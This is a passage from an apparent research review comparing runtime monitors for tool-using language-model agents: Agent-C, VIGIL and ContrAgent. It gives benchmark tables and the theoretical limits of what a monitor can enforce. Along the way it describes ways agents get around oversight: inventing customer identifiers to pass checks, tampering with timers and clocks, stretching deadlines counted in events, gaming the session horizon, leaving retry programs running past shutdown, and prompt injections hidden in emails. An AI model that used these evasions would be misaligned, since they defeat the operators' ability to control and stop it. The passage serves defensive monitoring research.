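Agent-C translates the rules and the log into first-order logic and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. If no continuation of the log could satisfy the rules, Agent-C discards the call. With open-weight models, it backtracks to the start of the call and generates a new one. Providers of closed models don't reveal the token probabilities that backtracking needs, so Agent-C prompts those models again. If it finds no acceptable call after a set number of attempts, it records an error for the model to read.

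Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where a second language model plays a customer of an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). Conformance is the share of runs that obey the written policies, and utility is the share that obey them and complete the task.

| Model and setting | Conformance, without → with Agent-C | Utility, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
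| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The Agent-C evaluation also included 17 tasks for each setting in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the harmful task in 29 percent of the shop cases. With Agent-C, no agent did so. Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

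The 100 percent conformance figure mainly confirms that Agent-C's enforcement works as designed, because Agent-C rejects every call that would make the encoded rules impossible to satisfy. Kamath and colleagues encoded the policies by hand in Agent-C's language and judged conformance from the finished logs. A mistake in the encoding could go unnoticed. The rise in utility is more informative because nothing in the design guarantees it. Dantas and colleagues give the conformance claim their lowest certainty rating because it rests on two studies in narrow domains.

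Agent-C can't express the rule about the retry program. Its language has no clock and no "next" operator, although Kamath and colleagues say they could add the operator. *After* can require the agent to stop the program eventually, but the log can always continue in a way that meets this requirement, so Agent-C can't reject a call because it delays the stop. If the agent ends the session without meeting the requirement, Agent-C marks the run as ended in error, and its formal guarantee doesn't cover such runs.

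### Counting events and reading clocks

Two systems from 2026 can express deadlines. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks agents that use skills, which are published packages of instructions, scripts and tools. Its language includes a bounded response, which requires one event to follow another within the next ℓ events. ContrAgent uses LTL on finite traces, and its "next" refers to the agent's next action, so a designer can write F≤3 *stop* by nesting "next" operators.

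ContrAgent also has a predicate for the time since an earlier event. The predicate reads a timestamp recorded by the framework, the software that runs the agent. Xiao and colleagues treat the predicate as an addition to the implementation and leave time out of their formal model.

| Monitor | Deadlines it can express | Source of the time | How the agent can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | none, only order | – | – |
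| VIGIL | within ℓ events | number of recorded events | by doing more work in each event |
| ContrAgent | within n actions | number of the agent's actions | by doing more work in each action |
| ContrAgent | within a number of seconds | the framework's timestamps | by changing the clock or the record, if it has access |

An agent can stretch a deadline measured in events without tampering, because a script that performs a hundred operations counts as one event and waiting doesn't count at all. Timestamps fix this only if they are reliable. Xiao and colleagues assume that the framework reports events faithfully and leave protecting those reports to others. An agent that runs code on the same machine may be able to alter the reports, as some agents have done with the timers in speed tests.

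Metric first-order temporal logic is more expressive, combining time intervals with statements about data. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) includes it in an offline study of recorded tool calls. Offline checking can find a missed deadline but can't prevent one. A designer might also accept missing up to one in a hundred of the past week's deadlines. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that plain past-time LTL, which looks backwards over the log, can't compute such rates.

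### Detection rates and side effects

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a skill's stated rules. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, two monitors that judge each action as the agent proposes it, and with a language model that read the whole log.

| Monitor | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
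| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |

VIGIL found 96 percent of the violations, but this probably overstates its performance in practice. Li and colleagues kept a run as a violation only if they could identify both the broken rule and the responsible events in the log, which leaves out many of the hardest cases. VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run on average. Translating the policy with a language model took 4.1 of those seconds, and a designer could save the translation and reuse it.

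Li and colleagues also ran 216 tasks with published skills. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 as violations. They reported, among other problems, that a set of NVIDIA skills had no limit on retries, which let an agent keep resubmitting jobs to a GPU cluster after failures. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. The reporting agent's retry program also has no retry limit.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on live agents in SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. Some tasks are permitted and some are forbidden.

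| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds to a task that typically took about 2 seconds. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent, whose verdicts don't depend on how well the agent reads instructions, still blocked 98 percent.

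In a separate test, they used ContrAgent to score recorded runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the domain, but it did not obey every rule in all four attempts on any of those tasks. Almost all of its successful runs broke a rule against sending text and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it succeeded and complied in all four attempts on 19 to 59 percent of tasks. A violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules the agents broke.

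Blocking can also leave an agent stuck. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which a monitor stopped up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the checks. These results seem to conflict with the gains in utility under Agent-C, though the study used two smaller open-weight models, and Agent-C makes the model generate an acceptable call instead of only refusing the bad one. No one has replicated the study's exact figures, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

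### Why a monitor can't make an agent act

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties, and Li and colleagues use this limit as their starting point. Such a monitor must stop the run just before a violation becomes final. It can't enforce a rule such as "eventually deliver the report", because delivery always remains possible and so no violation ever becomes final. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied more powerful monitors, which can also suppress the program's actions or insert their own.

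A deadline makes the rule a safety property, but this only guarantees that a monitor can *detect* a violation. If the agent has 3 seconds to act and does nothing, the monitor can't stop the deadline from passing. Schneider's result does not imply that a monitor can enforce every safety property.

When the deadline counts events, the monitor can prevent a formal violation by keeping new events out of the log. In the earlier log, it can reject every action at position 4 except stopping the retry program. But if the agent makes no further calls, the log stays at position 3, so the retry program keeps running and the deadline is never reached, much as in a timed automaton where time can't advance.

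The three systems intervene in different ways, but all have this limit. Agent-C can steer the model towards a different call but can't make it finish the task. VIGIL waits until the run ends to judge obligations that depend on a later event. ContrAgent can remind the agent of a required action and reject all others, but it evaluates its predicates, including the one for elapsed time, only when an event occurs. It therefore evaluates nothing while an agent stays silent after a shutdown request.

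A shutdown deadline needs a separate timer that starts when the request arrives and can end the agent's process without waiting for a tool call. The timer must run where the agent can't edit it and fire early enough for the shutdown to finish in time. It also needs permission to end any other process the agent has started. If one of these, such as a retry program, runs on another company's server, the timer may be unable to reach it.

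This works because ending the process satisfies the shutdown rule. It doesn't help with the rule that the agent must deliver a report within 10 steps. A monitor could insert a call that sends an unfinished draft, but it can't write the report.

### Errors in the rules and the labels

The monitor also needs the right formula. Dantas and colleagues report that language models translate English into well-formed LTL more than 90 percent of the time, but the formulas often have the wrong meaning. Similarly, in the PDDL benchmark, GPT-4o produced valid syntax in 96.1 percent of cases but the right meaning in only about a quarter.

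Some of VIGIL's false alarms came from this kind of error. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model dropped the word "bulk" from the rule, so VIGIL raised an alarm when an agent moved a single meeting. A deterministic program checks that each rule uses only actions and values that appear in the run, but it can't check whether the rule matches the designer's intention.

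Kamath and colleagues had better results when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules for the online shop. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, these rules gave the same conformance (100 percent) and utility (42.1 percent) as the handwritten ones. This is encouraging, but covers only one domain with a clearly written policy. For ContrAgent, a language model drafts the formulas and translates them back into English for a person to review. Xiao and colleagues leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

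A monitor with the right formula can still miss violations if its labels are wrong or incomplete. When Li and colleagues removed the step that extracts arguments from commands, the share of violations VIGIL found fell from 95.8 to 63.9 percent. Without the arguments, VIGIL can detect that the agent ran a command but not which file the command changed.

Missing rules can matter more than wrong labels. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs from many different models, and ContrAgent detected 75.1 percent of them. Using perfect labels for the most influential proposition raised the detection rate only to 75.4 percent. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to violations that their rules didn't cover.

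### What the event log misses

Monitors can prevent clock tampering when it appears as a recognisable tool call. A rule such as G ¬*edit_limit* would stop an agent that tries to raise its quota by editing a known file. But if the code inside a submitted kernel replaces a timing function, the log may show only the submission. VIGIL has the same limitation. In one run, an agent called a script that was supposed to create an encrypted archive. The script made an unencrypted one and deleted the original file without the required check. The log contained only the call to the script, so VIGIL missed the violation.

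ContrAgent's most useful feature against horizon gaming is its check at the end of a session. Like strong next, it treats an obligation that is still open at the end as a failure, so an agent can't cancel a shutdown obligation by ending its episode early. But the check doesn't change the agent's reward, so an agent can still gain from a risky action just before the end if no rule forbids it.

A monitor can catch some causes of post-deadline influence but not the later effects. The rule about the retry program works if the agent starts it with a call that the labelling function recognises. The rule fails if a script starts the program internally, or if the lasting effect comes from the text of the report. Text also causes problems in security tests. When Xiao and colleagues replayed attacks that hide instructions in emails and other tool outputs, 82 percent of the attacks that ContrAgent missed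 involved no malicious tool call.

The log also normally ends with the session, so it doesn't include the retry program's later emails. A designer can extend the log by making the program send its emails through the same monitored tool, so that each email is logged as a new event even after the agent is off. The monitor can then block those emails, but it can't detect a program that opens its own connection to the mail server.
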